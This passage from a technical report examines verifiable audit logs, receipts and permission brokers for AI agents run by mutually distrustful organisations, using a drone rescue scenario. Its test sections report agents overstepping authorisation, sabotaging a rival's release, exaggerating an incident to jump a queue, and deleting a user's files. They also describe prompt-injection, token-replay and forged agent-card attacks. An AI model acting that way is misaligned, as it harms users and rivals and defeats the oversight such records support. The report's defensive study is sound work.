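The experiments were done on large server processors, so they apply most directly to C's planner. They do not show that the same method works on the small chip in drone 20, though anyone who captures the drone would have plenty of time to attack that chip.

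Some commercial systems have responded by checking that a processor is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only listed processors in known places. A and B could apply this to the planner by running it in a building guarded by a neutral company. But drone 20 is kept overnight in B's depot, where A cannot rule out that someone has opened it. A can still use the drone's attestation to detect tampering by outsiders. To protect itself against B, A would do better to withhold boat positions outside the search area and compare the drone's reported track with A's radar.

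## Records that organisations which distrust each other can believe

Suppose drone 20 hits B's helicopter at 17:20. B blames C's planner for sending the drone north. C answers that the drone accepted the order, so B must have allowed it, and A's radar track matches neither account. Each organisation relies on records it kept itself.

### What a record has to contain

To answer the five questions from the start of the search, drone 20's record of the planner's last order would need roughly these fields:

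| Question | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | Agent, key | Planner 4 of C, hash of its certificate |
| On whose authority? | Principal, delegation chain | State A, hashes of the three grants |
| Is the act within that authority? | Full request, decision, policy version | Move to 30 km east, 28 km north, 200 m; allowed; B's policy, version 5 |
| Does the authority still hold? | Time, expiry, age of revocation list | 17:12 universal time, ends 18:00, list 8 minutes old |
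| What record will remain? | Outcome, record number, shared case number, signatures | Collision at 17:20, record 318, search 31 |

The policy version largely settles the dispute. At 16:50 B issued version 6, which closed the water beyond 25 kilometres north, but drone 20 was still applying version 5, which left it open. The order was within every limit stored on the drone. The drone received a revocation list at 17:04, so B had a working link and could have used it to send the new policy.

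A vaguer record would not help much. AIMS, the working-group draft that replaced the one by Kasselman and colleagues, requires seven fields in each audit record. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that these fields include the requested action but not the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. For drone 20, the missing detail would be the destination.

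In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026) store the version and hash of the rules behind each decision. An investigator who has the same rules can rerun the check and compare the result with the recorded one. In *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) would also log every grant, change and withdrawal of authority. B's policy change at 16:50 would be one entry, and reading the entries in order would show what was permitted at any moment.

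The drone makes its decision before the outcome is known, so it has to record the two in separate entries. *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, pairs a signed permit, which fixes the exact request before an agent sends it, with a closure record of what the agent sent. Before the drone moves, the first entry has to be in storage that can survive a crash. A drone can sink with its storage, so drone 20 should also give a copy to a nearby boat.

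### From a hash chain to a growing log

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that others can detect later changes or deletions. The simplest kind is a hash chain. B's software computes a running value c, which combines the previous value with the hash of the new record:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(recordᵢ))

The sign ‖ means joining the two values end to end. If B later changes "allowed" to "refused" in record 318, c₃₁₈ and every value after it change. But B can recompute them all in seconds, because hashing needs no secret. The chain protects A only once A holds a copy of a later value, since B cannot construct an altered history that produces the same value.

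Hash chains are also slow to check. To prove that record 318 belongs to a chain of 1,048,576 records, B would have to send the hashes of the 1,048,258 records after it, about 33.5 megabytes.

A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and continues until one value remains, the root. In a log of eight records, B can prove that record 3 is included by sending A three hashes: h₄ for record 4, h₁₋₂ for records 1 and 2, and h₅₋₈ for the second half. A computes h₃ from the record itself and then works upwards:

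h₃₋₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

h₁₋₄ = H(h₁₋₂ ‖ h₃₋₄)

root = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₈)

If the result equals the root that A already holds, record 3 is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. An inclusion proof for a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records takes 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes, which a slow satellite link can carry. Six drones each writing one record a second would produce that many records in about two days.

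B signs each new root together with the log's size and the time. A then needs proof that the log has only grown since the last signed summary. Suppose A holds the summary for six records and B presents one for eight. B sends h₁₋₄, h₅₋₆ and h₇₋₈, and A computes both roots:

old root = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ h₅₋₆)

new root = H(h₁₋₄ ‖ H(h₅₋₆ ‖ h₇₋₈))

If both match the roots B signed, the first six records are the same in both versions. A can check this without reading any of them.

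Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates, uses these proofs, and *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) credits it with standardising them for a public system. Certificate issuers submit new certificates to logs, and each log's operator signs a promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours. Browsers can require such promises, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, which has exposed wrongly issued ones. The system depends on people checking the logs. Likewise, A would find a false entry about boat 3 in B's log only by reading the entries about its own boats.

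### Different logs for different readers

B could keep two logs, one for C in which drone 20 allowed the order and one for A in which it refused. Both would pass the checks described so far, because A and C would each see a log that only grows. A and C can expose B by comparing the signed summaries they received. If two summaries signed by B show the same log size but different roots, they prove the fraud to anyone.

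A and C may not compare summaries in time, so newer logs use witnesses, which are independent parties that also sign them. A witness remembers the last summary it signed. When B presents a new one, the witness asks for proof that the log has only grown, and refuses to sign if the proof fails. Readers accept a summary only if enough witnesses have signed it.

Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so B would need three dishonest witnesses to maintain two accepted logs. However, B cannot issue an accepted summary while two witnesses are unreachable. A, B and C could each appoint one witness, and rescue centres in two uninvolved states could supply the others. The witnesses receive only roots and proofs, so they learn almost nothing about the search.

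During an outage, drone 20 cannot reach the witnesses, but it can give its latest signed summary to every boat it meets. The boats can pass the summaries on when they regain contact. If B has changed the drone's log in the meantime, one of those summaries will conflict with the new version.

### Acts that nobody records

Signatures and witnesses can't reveal an order that C never logged, because they protect only the entries C submitted. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible cases. In both, C's log lists the same two orders, each with valid permission from A. In the second case, the planner also sent a third order without permission, and C left it out. A test that uses only C's log must therefore give the same verdict in both cases. If the verdict is that A had permitted every order, it is false in the second case.

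Zhao also cites a 2026 experiment by Dai and colleagues on the software that runs an agent. A hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

The remedy is a second record, written by somebody else. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel developed a full system of this kind for computer networks in *PeerReview* (2007). Applied to the search, it would work as follows:

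1. C's planner enters the order in its own log and sends it to drone 20 with a signature over the log's latest hash.
2. The drone checks the signature, enters the order in its own log, and returns an acknowledgement signed in the same way.
3. Each machine forwards the other's signed hash to the witnesses responsible for the other machine.
4. The witnesses fetch both logs, check them against the signed hashes, and rerun each machine's program on the recorded inputs to see whether it should have sent those messages.

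C can no longer drop the order, because drone 20 holds C's signature over a log that includes it. For the same reason, B cannot deny receiving it. A machine that does not answer its witnesses is suspected until it does. A machine whose log contradicts its signatures is exposed, with evidence anyone can check. PeerReview needs at least one honest witness for each machine.

Witnesses can check a program's output by rerunning it only if the program always gives the same output for the same input. The drone's permission check should meet this condition, but a planner based on a language model may produce a different plan each time. The witnesses could then establish which order the planner sent, but not whether it should have sent that order.

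Two-sided receipts also require one side to sign first. If B's drone 20 signs for an order and C's planner never signs for the outcome, only C has evidence it can use against the other. The two parties cannot prevent this without a third, and a refusal to sign looks the same as a broken radio. Numbering the receipts makes some gaps visible. If C holds receipts 41 and 43 from drone 20, B will have to account for 42.

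*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a design that relies only on the party that receives the request. The receiving service signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a witnessed log. The owner's encryption key is part of the signed authorisation token, so neither the agent nor its operator can substitute another. In the search, B's drones would issue receipts for C's orders, and A could reconstruct its contractor's conduct without C's logs.

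A receipt is 467 bytes. On a laptop with a simulated log, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds. Figuera reports that no service has adopted Sello, because services have no particular reason to issue receipts. A could give B a reason by requiring receipts in their agreement.

Sello cannot detect a false account on which B and C agree, or an action that never reaches a machine that issues receipts. A log operator could also return some genuine receipts and withhold others, because proving that one receipt is in the log does not show that the operator has returned them all. To guard against this, A can download the whole log or have B publish each receipt in several logs.

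Missing records limit what investigators can conclude. Zhao classifies claims as supported, contradicted or undecidable. If A's list of permissions is complete, a single order without permission contradicts the claim that A permitted every order. To support the claim, investigators need independent records that would have revealed any order without permission. If A's server has lost its list for that hour, A may have permitted the order and lost the record, so the claim is undecidable.

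Zhao's proofs assume that independent record keepers are accurate and that the audited party may omit acts but never invents them, but neither assumption is safe between two states.

### False entries and disputed clocks

B could program drone 20 to record a false altitude from the start, and the drone's signature on the record would still be valid. Attestation can show that the drone started approved recording software, but B could feed that software false sensor readings at the depot.

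A better check is a record from somebody with different interests, such as A's radar data or the satellite company's list of messages. It also helps if B has to publish a hash of each record quickly, for example within a minute. B then has to choose any false altitude before it knows what A's radar detected. Without the deadline, B could wait until after the collision and fit its record to the other evidence.

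The machines' clocks may also disagree. C's log may show that the planner sent the order at 17:14, two minutes after drone 20 recorded receiving it. Hashes can establish the sequence without a clock, because a receipt that contains the order's hash must be later than the order. To show roughly when it wrote a record, drone 20 can include the latest witnessed summary in it. If that summary dates from 17:10 and the record appears in the 17:15 summary, the drone wrote the record between those times, whatever its own clock said. A 45-minute outage could widen that interval to 45 minutes or more.

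Figuera uses the log's time to deal with stolen keys. A receipt remains valid if it entered the log before the key's revocation, whatever time the receipt gives, so a thief can't get a forgery accepted by backdating it. But the rule suits online services better than drones. If drone 20 signs a genuine receipt at 16:20, B revokes its key at 17:00 and the drone reconnects at 17:05, the receipt will be rejected. Investigators might still accept it if, before 17:00, a boat had passed on a summary that covered it.

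### Sharing evidence without exposing operations

B will not want to publish its drones' positions so that A can check them later. It can publish commitments instead. For each record, B picks a long random number r, publishes a hash and keeps both r and the record secret:

commitment = H(r ‖ record)

To open the commitment later, B reveals r and the record, and investigators recompute the hash. The random number r is essential because it makes guessing infeasible even when the record itself is easy to guess. On a grid of 100-metre squares, the search area of 60 by 40 kilometres has 240,000 squares, which gives 345.6 million combinations of place and minute over a day. Without r, if the rest of the record were predictable, a computer that tried ten million hashes a second could test every combination in about 35 seconds.

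Kuehlewind and Birkholz would let parties register only a hash and keep the content elsewhere, but they warn that even a hash reveals that something happened at that time. To hide this, B could publish one root every ten minutes, whether or not its drones had done anything, but investigators could then place each event only within a ten-minute window. Investigators would also depend on B to open the commitments. B can't open a commitment to a different record, but it can refuse to open it or claim to have lost r.

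With selective disclosure, B commits to each field separately and combines the fields of one record in a small Merkle tree. B could then show investigators drone 20's altitude at 17:20 without revealing the drone's position. In a record with eight fields, the proof for one field takes three hashes. But investigators can't search the hidden fields for earlier near misses, and an altitude may mislead them if they don't know where the drone was. To show that no drone exceeded 400 metres all afternoon, B would have to reveal the altitude in every record or supply a zero-knowledge proof.

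The third option is for a neutral party to hold complete encrypted logs, with the key split so that any two of A, B and a court can open them. B can't then withhold a record after the collision, which makes this the most useful arrangement for investigators. But they may have to wait for a court, and until then nobody knows whether the sealed files are complete or even readable. The holder could open a few old records at random to test this. The store would also attract spies, although they would need two shares of the key as well as the files.

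Delegation chains can expose secrets too, because they may name C's subcontractors. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest that when a chain leaves an organisation, the organisation replace the earlier part with an identifier that only it can interpret. B's investigators would then have to ask A or C who originated the order, and could not trace it if both refused.

### Current designs for agents

The IETF's work on supply-chain transparency, known as SCITT, provides a common basis for such logs. An issuer signs a statement, and a transparency service enters it in a log and returns a receipt. Others can then check the receipt together with the statement. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists the architecture as RFC 9943, published in June 2026 as a proposed standard. According to the IETF text, the architecture covers statements about goods by a single issuer.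 The planner and the drone would therefore have to register separate statements that refer to each other.

Several Internet-Drafts adapt SCITT to agents. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) defines receipts that record an agent's action, the class of its principal, the verdict and, where the issuer records it, the policy. Each receipt also contains a commitment to the previous one. Another IETF submission requires that omissions be detectable and that independent parties hold the evidence, because operators can change their own logs. Outside SCITT, *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) allows an optional second signature from the caller, which A and B would have to make compulsory if they wanted two-sided receipts.

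Most existing receipt designs keep the signing key on the operator's side. Figuera compared seven designs with Sello and found that none does all four of these things: have the receiving service sign independently, encrypt receipts for the owner, publish them in a witnessed log, and let the owner find them there. Zhao reports that two broader standards for AI logging, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1, are close to completion.

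Kuehlewind and Birkholz go furthest towards linking records across organisations. In their architecture, the user, the agent and the service each write their own records. Every record carries a shared identifier and refers to the event that led to it. Investigators could use these references to connect the coordinator's instruction in A's log, the order in C's and the movement in B's, without a central log. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which each organisation signs its own segment of the record and a shared identity system connects the segments.

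Both are proposals. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft expires on 19 November 2026, and its field names are placeholders. They acknowledge that it does not solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who all collude. A and B would have to build the links themselves and agree, before the first launch, on the shared identifiers, the witnesses and the conditions for opening sealed records.

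## What controlled tests show

Most of the methods described so far are designs or prototypes. A controlled test runs the same task with and without a check to see whether the check blocks a known failure. It can't show how real rival operators would behave, or whether the check would stop an attack nobody has thought of. In each test below, a single research team ran all the agents, mostly in simulated offices and software systems. None of the tests used agents from organisations with truly separate trust domains, so applying the results to A, B and C takes some inference.

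Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should cover both what agents did and which unauthorised acts remained possible. An agent may behave well in a thousand runs and still hold a credential for the whole fleet, which an attacker could use in the next run.

### Attacks on permission checks

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) measured what an attacker can do after taking complete control of an agent. They compared two ways of running a group of agents. In the first, modelled on common practice, the main agent holds a single broad credential, passes it unchanged to its helpers, and uses its own language model to decide whether an action is allowed. In the second, every request goes through a broker, a separate program that checks a narrow, short-lived token tied to one agent.

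Researchers tried four attacks on a system with and without a broker: tricking an agent into misusing its authority, replaying a stolen token, gaining wider permissions through prompt injection, and taking over a helper. All four succeeded without the broker and failed with it. In 2,000 random scenarios in an artificial system, a hijacked helper with a broad credential could perform all 8,100 actions, compared with an average of 1.5 when the broker was used.

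These numbers mainly confirm that the broker works as designed. The attacks were scripted and involved no language model, and Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a related product. A stolen token still worked when the attacker could also present the victim's machine identity, as a fishing crew might if it captured a boat that was still running. Like macaroons, the broker's tokens depend on one secret, and A and B would have to decide which of them holds it.

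Dantuluri and Sundi also examined four widely used products. They ran LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in authorisation in any of the three. They read the specification of the fourth, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. The specification ties each token to one server but does not require agents to narrow a permission when they pass it on.

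Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, evaluated a similar design on 3,154 cases, including three public collections of attacks on agents. In one part, he inserted the attacker's request directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the test did not depend on whether a particular model would follow the injected text. Across 949 pairs of a task and an attack, the checks also reduced the agents' usefulness for legitimate work, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

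### Misleading descriptions

The Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different suppliers find and contact each other. Each agent publishes a description of itself, called an agent card, which other agents may use to choose a partner. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) considers an attacker who publishes a malicious card on a web domain they registered, or who takes over an honest operator's domain and replaces its card. The card passes the format check because the attack is in its free text. An orchestrator, the agent that hands out work, may then choose the attacker's agent or send it confidential details.

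A signature on the card would not prevent the first attack, because the attacker really owns the domain. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) examines how much authority an orchestrator then gives another agent because of the identity that agent displays. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) applies equivalent tests to four frameworks, using injected messages and false identity claims to try to trigger privileged operations.

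Wording can change an agent's behaviour even when every description is true. Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, had two copies of the same model each prepare a software release on shared computers before a deadline. Each agent had the technical permission to cancel any job, but its written instructions assigned it only its own release. In half the conditions, Kanchi rewarded the agents competitively:

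reward = 50 + (own score − rival's score) / 2

An agent with a score of 0 gets no reward if its rival has 100. If the agent cancels the rival's release, both scores are 0 and the agent's reward rises to 50.

Kanchi also varied whether the agent's list of options included actions on the rival's release, and whether the list stated what those actions would do. The table shows the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered with its rival.

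| Reward | Rival's release listed | Effect stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | No | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Yes | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competitive | Yes | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Competitive | Yes | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents could cancel a rival's job in every condition, so the differences came from the reward and the list, not from permissions. Whoever writes the list therefore has some control over the agent, but the log will record only that the agent acted. These results should be read with some caution because GLM-5 gave empty answers to about a third of calls in some of the unlisted conditions. The agent that started behind also never finished its own release in this experiment, although a perfect player could have, so it was not giving up a legal route it was likely to complete.

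Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs. When they explained their refusals, they usually mentioned harm or unfairness to the other agent, and less often the limits of their assignment, so they might overstep those limits in a case that looked harmless. The samples are also small, and ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 26 per cent.

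### Enforcement between rivals

In a second simulated system, Kanchi tested two defences that ran outside the acting model. Two agents each had to resolve a security incident in a shared queue, and both could meet their deadlines if they took turns. One defence was a fixed program that refused any request concerning another agent's incident. The other was a separate language model that judged each request before it took effect.

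Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with its rival in 27 of 40 runs, DeepSeek V3.2 in 24 and GLM-5 in 3. Both defences reduced this to zero for all three models. The fixed program was certain to reach zero because it refused exactly the acts that Kanchi counted as violations. The rival's missed deadlines are more informative. Without a defence, the rival missed its deadline in 15 runs with Claude and 14 with DeepSeek, but it missed none with the fixed program.

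Even with the judge, one rival missed its deadline because the other agent had exaggerated the severity of its own incident and moved ahead in the queue. Neither defence could detect this, because the request named only the agent's own incident. In the search, one of B's drones could report a false battery emergency and take the landing deck that A's drone needed. The report would concern only B's drone, so it would pass a check of whose machine it named. A would need independent evidence of the battery's charge.

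Kanchi's experiment also lost some of its own records. A network outage and an expired login crashed 50 runs, and the control program deleted their partial logs before trying again. Kanchi could not recover any violations those logs may have contained. The experiment used hash chains, which protected the entries in the remaining logs but did not protect against the deletion of whole files.

### Restrictions lost between agents

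Suppose A's coordinator asks C to plan a new search pattern but not to move any drones until she approves it. C's lead planner passes the task to a helper as "carry out the new search pattern", leaving out the need for the coordinator's approval.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of failure with 600 office tasks and no attackers. In one task, the user asks the agents to check and prepare a batch of supplier payments, but says that making the payments must wait for later approval. The agents have tools for both preparing and making the payments. The study covered single agents, networks of equal agents, and hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work. It recorded 90,000 runs, with and without defences.

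On average across five models, a single agent carried out a reserved action in 0.4 per cent of tasks, networks of equals in 0.7 per cent, and hierarchies in 11.7 per cent. In hierarchies, the rate rose from 2.7 per cent with one level of supervisors to 19.8 per cent with three. Operators still have a reason to use hierarchies, which completed the required work in 97.1 per cent of tasks, compared with 86.1 per cent for networks of equals.

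More than seven in ten of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, but the choice of model for the later steps still mattered. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol supervised copies of itself, the hierarchies carried out reserved actions in 1.0 per cent of tasks on average. When it supervised the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9 per cent. Sol lost the restrictions about as often in both cases, but its copies mostly refrained from acting on the faulty instructions. A can therefore infer little from a good test result for C's lead planner about a system in which cheaper models do the rest of the work.

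Xu and colleagues compared two defences. In the first, a separate agent turned the user's original request into rules, and a monitor checked every action against them. This reduced reserved actions in every model configuration, blocked at most 3.5 per cent of the required actions, and changed task completion by at most 4.5 percentage points. In the second, each agent passed a set of permissions down the chain and could narrow but not widen it. This stopped reserved actions completely, but it blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the required actions and lowered task completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points.

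This is evidence against letting language models choose how far to narrow a permission, not against attenuation itself. The agents did not know what later agents would need, so they removed too much. The monitor that used the original request also had the advantage of seeing everything the user had written, but A may not want B's drone to read its instructions to C. A could instead sign a short list of reserved acts that travels unchanged with the credential, while fixed rules narrow the permission. Xu and colleagues did not test that combination. Their main runs with defences also approved every request for confirmation automatically, so those runs don't show how well a human supervisor would have done.

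### Overstepping without an attacker

The agents in Kanchi's experiment had a reason to harm a rival, but agents also exceed their instructions without such a reason. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases. In one case, a user asked for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archived and deleted some itself. The test system left such acts technically possible and always offered a permitted way to finish the task.

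Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, ran every task in three software frameworks and at two levels of reasoning effort. They exceeded their authorisation in 19.2 per cent of 6,864 runs, with rates for individual combinations ranging from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent. More reasoning made almost no difference to the overall rate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what was authorised. This overstates the risk, because they built each task around a known failure and ordinary work contains fewer opportunities to overstep.

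In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, such as a misleading note or a colleague's message, than under a malicious injection (23.5 against 17.6 per cent). An operator that tests only for attacks would miss much of the problem. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the others. Consulting the user may not have caused the difference, since the same agents may be more careful in other ways. It would also be hard to do at sea, where A's coordinator could be unreachable.

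*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates in a harder test. Each of the 648 tasks could be completed by a permitted route but also offered a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email needed only the contact details it had been given, but it could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox. The most capable of the 13 models took an unauthorised shortcut in 43 to 61 per cent of runs. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if the agent took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs, so they describe the results as a stress test, not an estimate for everyday use.

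Low overstepping rates also need careful interpretation, because an agent that does little has few chances to exceed its scope. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 2.9 per cent of runs, but it succeeded at the task in only 27 per cent. This may explain why Cao and colleagues found that overstepping rose with ability. Zhang and colleagues found no link between completion and overstepping, possibly because most of the models they tested completed about 95 per cent of tasks and so differed little in ability.

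In Cao and colleagues' test, at least one model completed 86 per cent of the analysed tasks without overstepping, so a permitted route usually existed. But people who checked a random sample of 20 tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70 per cent. Some of the measured violations may therefore reflect badly constructed tasks.

Researchers also draw the boundary in different places. *OverAct* (2026) compares the tools an agent uses in 720 test episodes with the minimum the user's literal words require. This makes the result easy to reproduce, but the user may have welcomed some of the extra steps. If B's drone photographed a life raft just outside its assigned area, for example, a strict test would count a violation, even though both coastguards would probably want the picture.

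Agents also overstep their permissions outside tests. Xu and colleagues cite a case from July 2026 in which a user asked an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol to clean up one project directory, and one of the agent's helpers deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced this to the agent's full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised. B therefore has another reason to enforce its limits on the drone instead of relying on the planner to respect them.

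### Time, message size and energy

For software agents, the permission check itself takes very little time. The table gives typical times, except for Muruaga's figure, which is the time within which 99 per cent of checks finished. Figuera's receipts are the signed records described in the previous section.

| Operation | Time | How researchers measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Dantuluri and Sundi: decide on one request | 0.0026 ms | Laptop |
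| Dantuluri and Sundi: issue a narrower token | 0.0054 ms | Laptop |
| Muruaga: check one request and its history | 0.24 ms | Idle computer |
| Figuera: create one receipt | 0.45 ms | Laptop, simulated log |
| Kanchi: ask a second language model | 820 ms | Cloud service |
| Aydin and colleagues: admit one drone to a group, t = 6 | About 7 ms | Network simulation |
| Aydin and colleagues: admit one drone through 5G | 22 ms | Network simulation |

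The broker's figures cover only its own computation. If drone 20 had to consult a broker on land through a geostationary satellite, the radio signal alone would take almost half a second to travel there and back, which is a good reason to put the check on the drone. Kanchi's language-model judge added roughly 8 to 25 seconds over a whole task of 10 to 30 calls, a delay that may be acceptable for planning a search pattern but not for avoiding a helicopter.

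Message size can also matter more than computing time. Lassfolk and Kari's authentication fields take up about 130 bytes, and one of Figuera's receipts takes 467, for a total of about 600 bytes, or 4,800 bits. Sending them over a slow, 2,400-bit-per-second satellite link takes two seconds, while creating the receipt takes less than a millisecond. B could save time by sending receipts later or only for risky acts, but any unsent receipts would be lost if the drone sank.

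Checks that use language models also cost money and use computing power. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the defence based on the original request added 6.6 to 19.3 per cent to the text the models processed. Passing permissions down the chain added 16.2 to 42.0 per cent. These checks probably hinder a rescue more by wrongly refusing work than by adding this processing.

The evidence for drones is weaker because none of the drone figures here comes from a flight. Aydin and colleagues simulated one phone, one base station and the network's servers with default settings, and measured a wireless transfer between two simulated devices. They took the encryption times from earlier work. A transfer took 0.6 milliseconds and the main mathematical operation took 0.612 milliseconds, which together give their formula of about 1.2t milliseconds per drone. The simulation is therefore useful for comparing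 the number of steps, but not for comparing performance in wind, at long range or under jamming.

Their estimate of 0.6 seconds for admitting 100 drones also contains an arithmetic error. One hundred transfers of 0.6 milliseconds take 60 milliseconds, not 600. With the group check added, the total is below 0.07 seconds. 5G takes 2.2 seconds, so their method would be about thirty times as fast, instead of about four times. The corrected total still assumes that none of the 100 messages collide or get lost.

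*A Blockchain-Based Trust Framework for Resilient Cross-Domain UAV Service Orchestration* is closer to this report's topic because its drones belong to several administrative domains. A case study compares its ledger-based scheme with a central authority and with a fixed coordinator. Authentication took longer in all three as the chain of drones grew, but the ledger-based scheme had the lowest delays. It checks every drone once before the task begins, then uses short credentials for each handover. A server in the sending drone's domain must sign each handover, so the scheme would have difficulty during an outage. The domains in the case study were also part of a single experimental design and had no conflicting interests or secrets.

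Aydin and colleagues give no energy measurements, and the ledger proposal lists energy efficiency among its open problems. A rough calculation suggests that computation uses little of a flying drone's energy. If the processor draws 5 watts, the 0.612-millisecond operation uses about 3 millijoules, which a drone that needs 200 watts to hover would use in 15 millionths of a second. Energy use matters more for a buoy that listens on battery power for months, or for a drone that must keep its radio on to receive revocation lists. Operators of those machines would need measurements on the actual radios and batteries.

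## What systems shared between states show

A research team that runs every agent itself can't reproduce the distrust between A and B. States have dealt with such distrust for decades in other systems that exchange keys or signed data. Electronic passports, the US government's certificate links with defence contractors, military identification of aircraft and nuclear monitoring have all run long enough to show where such systems fail. Nobody designed them for autonomous fleets, and people still make most of the decisions in them. Their methods for exchanging keys suit fleets better than those for granting permission.

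### Electronic passports

The chip in an electronic passport holds the traveller's details and photograph, signed by the issuing state. Each state keeps its own root key, which it uses to certify the document signers that sign its passports. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the format and calls the arrangement a state-managed trust framework with no single root.

States can exchange root certificates directly or through ICAO's Public Key Directory, which opened in 2007. To join the directory, a state files a notice, pays a fee and deposits its root certificate with ICAO at a ceremony. Before the ceremony, the state must send the certificate to ICAO by what ICAO calls "strictly secure diplomatic means". This can be a diplomatic pouch, or an ordinary email if ICAO checks the certificate against a printed hash that arrives by diplomatic mail. After the ceremony,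 ICAO uses the certificate to check everything the state uploads. According to ICAO's *PKD Board Annual Report 2025* (2026), 24 ceremonies took place in 2025, 13 with a representative present in Montreal. Membership for 2026 costs about $18,400.

The directory had 110 participants in June 2026 (ICAO, 2026). They include the United States, China, Iran, Russia and Ukraine, so states can exchange keys even while in open conflict. A few participants, such as the United Nations, are not states. More than 160 states issue electronic passports, which means many issuers have not joined. When ICAO wrote to these states in 2024, seven replied. Their reasons for not joining included cost, lack of knowledge and unfinished internal discussions about which authority was responsible (ICAO, 2025).

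ICAO also publishes a signed list of roots, which held 536 certificates from 95 issuers at the end of 2025. Anyone can download it for free, but ICAO updates it only periodically, so a new root may be missing for a while.

A border system that makes the full check goes through three steps:

1. It verifies the signature on the chip's data with the document signer's certificate.
2. It verifies that certificate with the issuing state's root.
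3. It confirms that no certificate it has used is on a current revocation list.

A valid signature on a passport chip's data shows that the state signed the data and that nobody has changed them since. It does not show that the chip is the original, because an exact copy of the data carries the same signature. To detect a copy, the border system needs a passport that works like a key-bound token, with a chip that can answer a fresh challenge.

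ICAO's 2026 figures count the members of the directory, not the borders that make these checks, and a member may upload its own keys without ever using anyone else's. In ICAO's *Propuesta de oportunidades de mejora en la implementación del Directorio de Claves* (2025), Argentina and 16 supporting states reported that some countries do not regularly download certificates and revocation lists. They warned that border officers could then miss forged passports and altered chips. Newer members also tend to have little experience issuing or verifying electronic documents, according to ICAO (2026).

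The United States joined the directory in November 2007. In 2010 its congressional auditor, GAO, recommended that the Department of Homeland Security build the systems needed to verify passport signatures fully at the border. The department agreed, but GAO later closed the recommendation as not implemented. Biometric Update reported that in 2018 the border agency still did not verify the issuing country's certificate. Officers relied partly on comparing the chip with the printed page, a check that a forger can pass by writing the same false details in both places. These reports do not cover current practice at American borders, but they show that a rich, early member exchanged keys for a decade without fully using them.

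Missing certificates can cause a failure that is harder to notice. ICAO's guidance for border authorities explains that a state without another state's root certificate can program its inspection system to skip the signature check and read the chip's data anyway. ICAO says that a passport whose chip nobody authenticates has little advantage over a traditional one. If B's engineers configured drone 20 this way, it would treat an unverifiable planner much like a verified one. Its software should instead refuse the order or perform only the few acts that need no proof of identity, and in either case record which certificate was missing.

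Mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao run separate passport issuers under one country code, so software using the directory also has to read the organisation field to tell them apart. Similarly, a drone that recognised partners by country alone would be unable to tell a state's coastguard from its navy.

For A and B, the most useful parts are the separate roots and the exchange of keys through diplomatic channels. The two coastguards could hand over root certificates in port and compare printed hashes, even if they trusted each other in nothing else. The directory's operator can also change. Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026) describes how the German company handed the directory over to Netrust after running it for ten years. Passports kept working because the operator only distributes the keys, which belong to the states.

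The timing of passport checks suits autonomous fleets poorly. ICAO's passport standard requires states to issue a revocation list at least every 90 days, or within 48 hours of a revocation, but a captured boat could do its damage long before that. A border officer who doubts a traveller can also send them to a second desk, while a drone may have seconds to decide and nobody to ask. A valid passport authenticates its holder but does not give them permission to enter.

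### The US Federal Bridge

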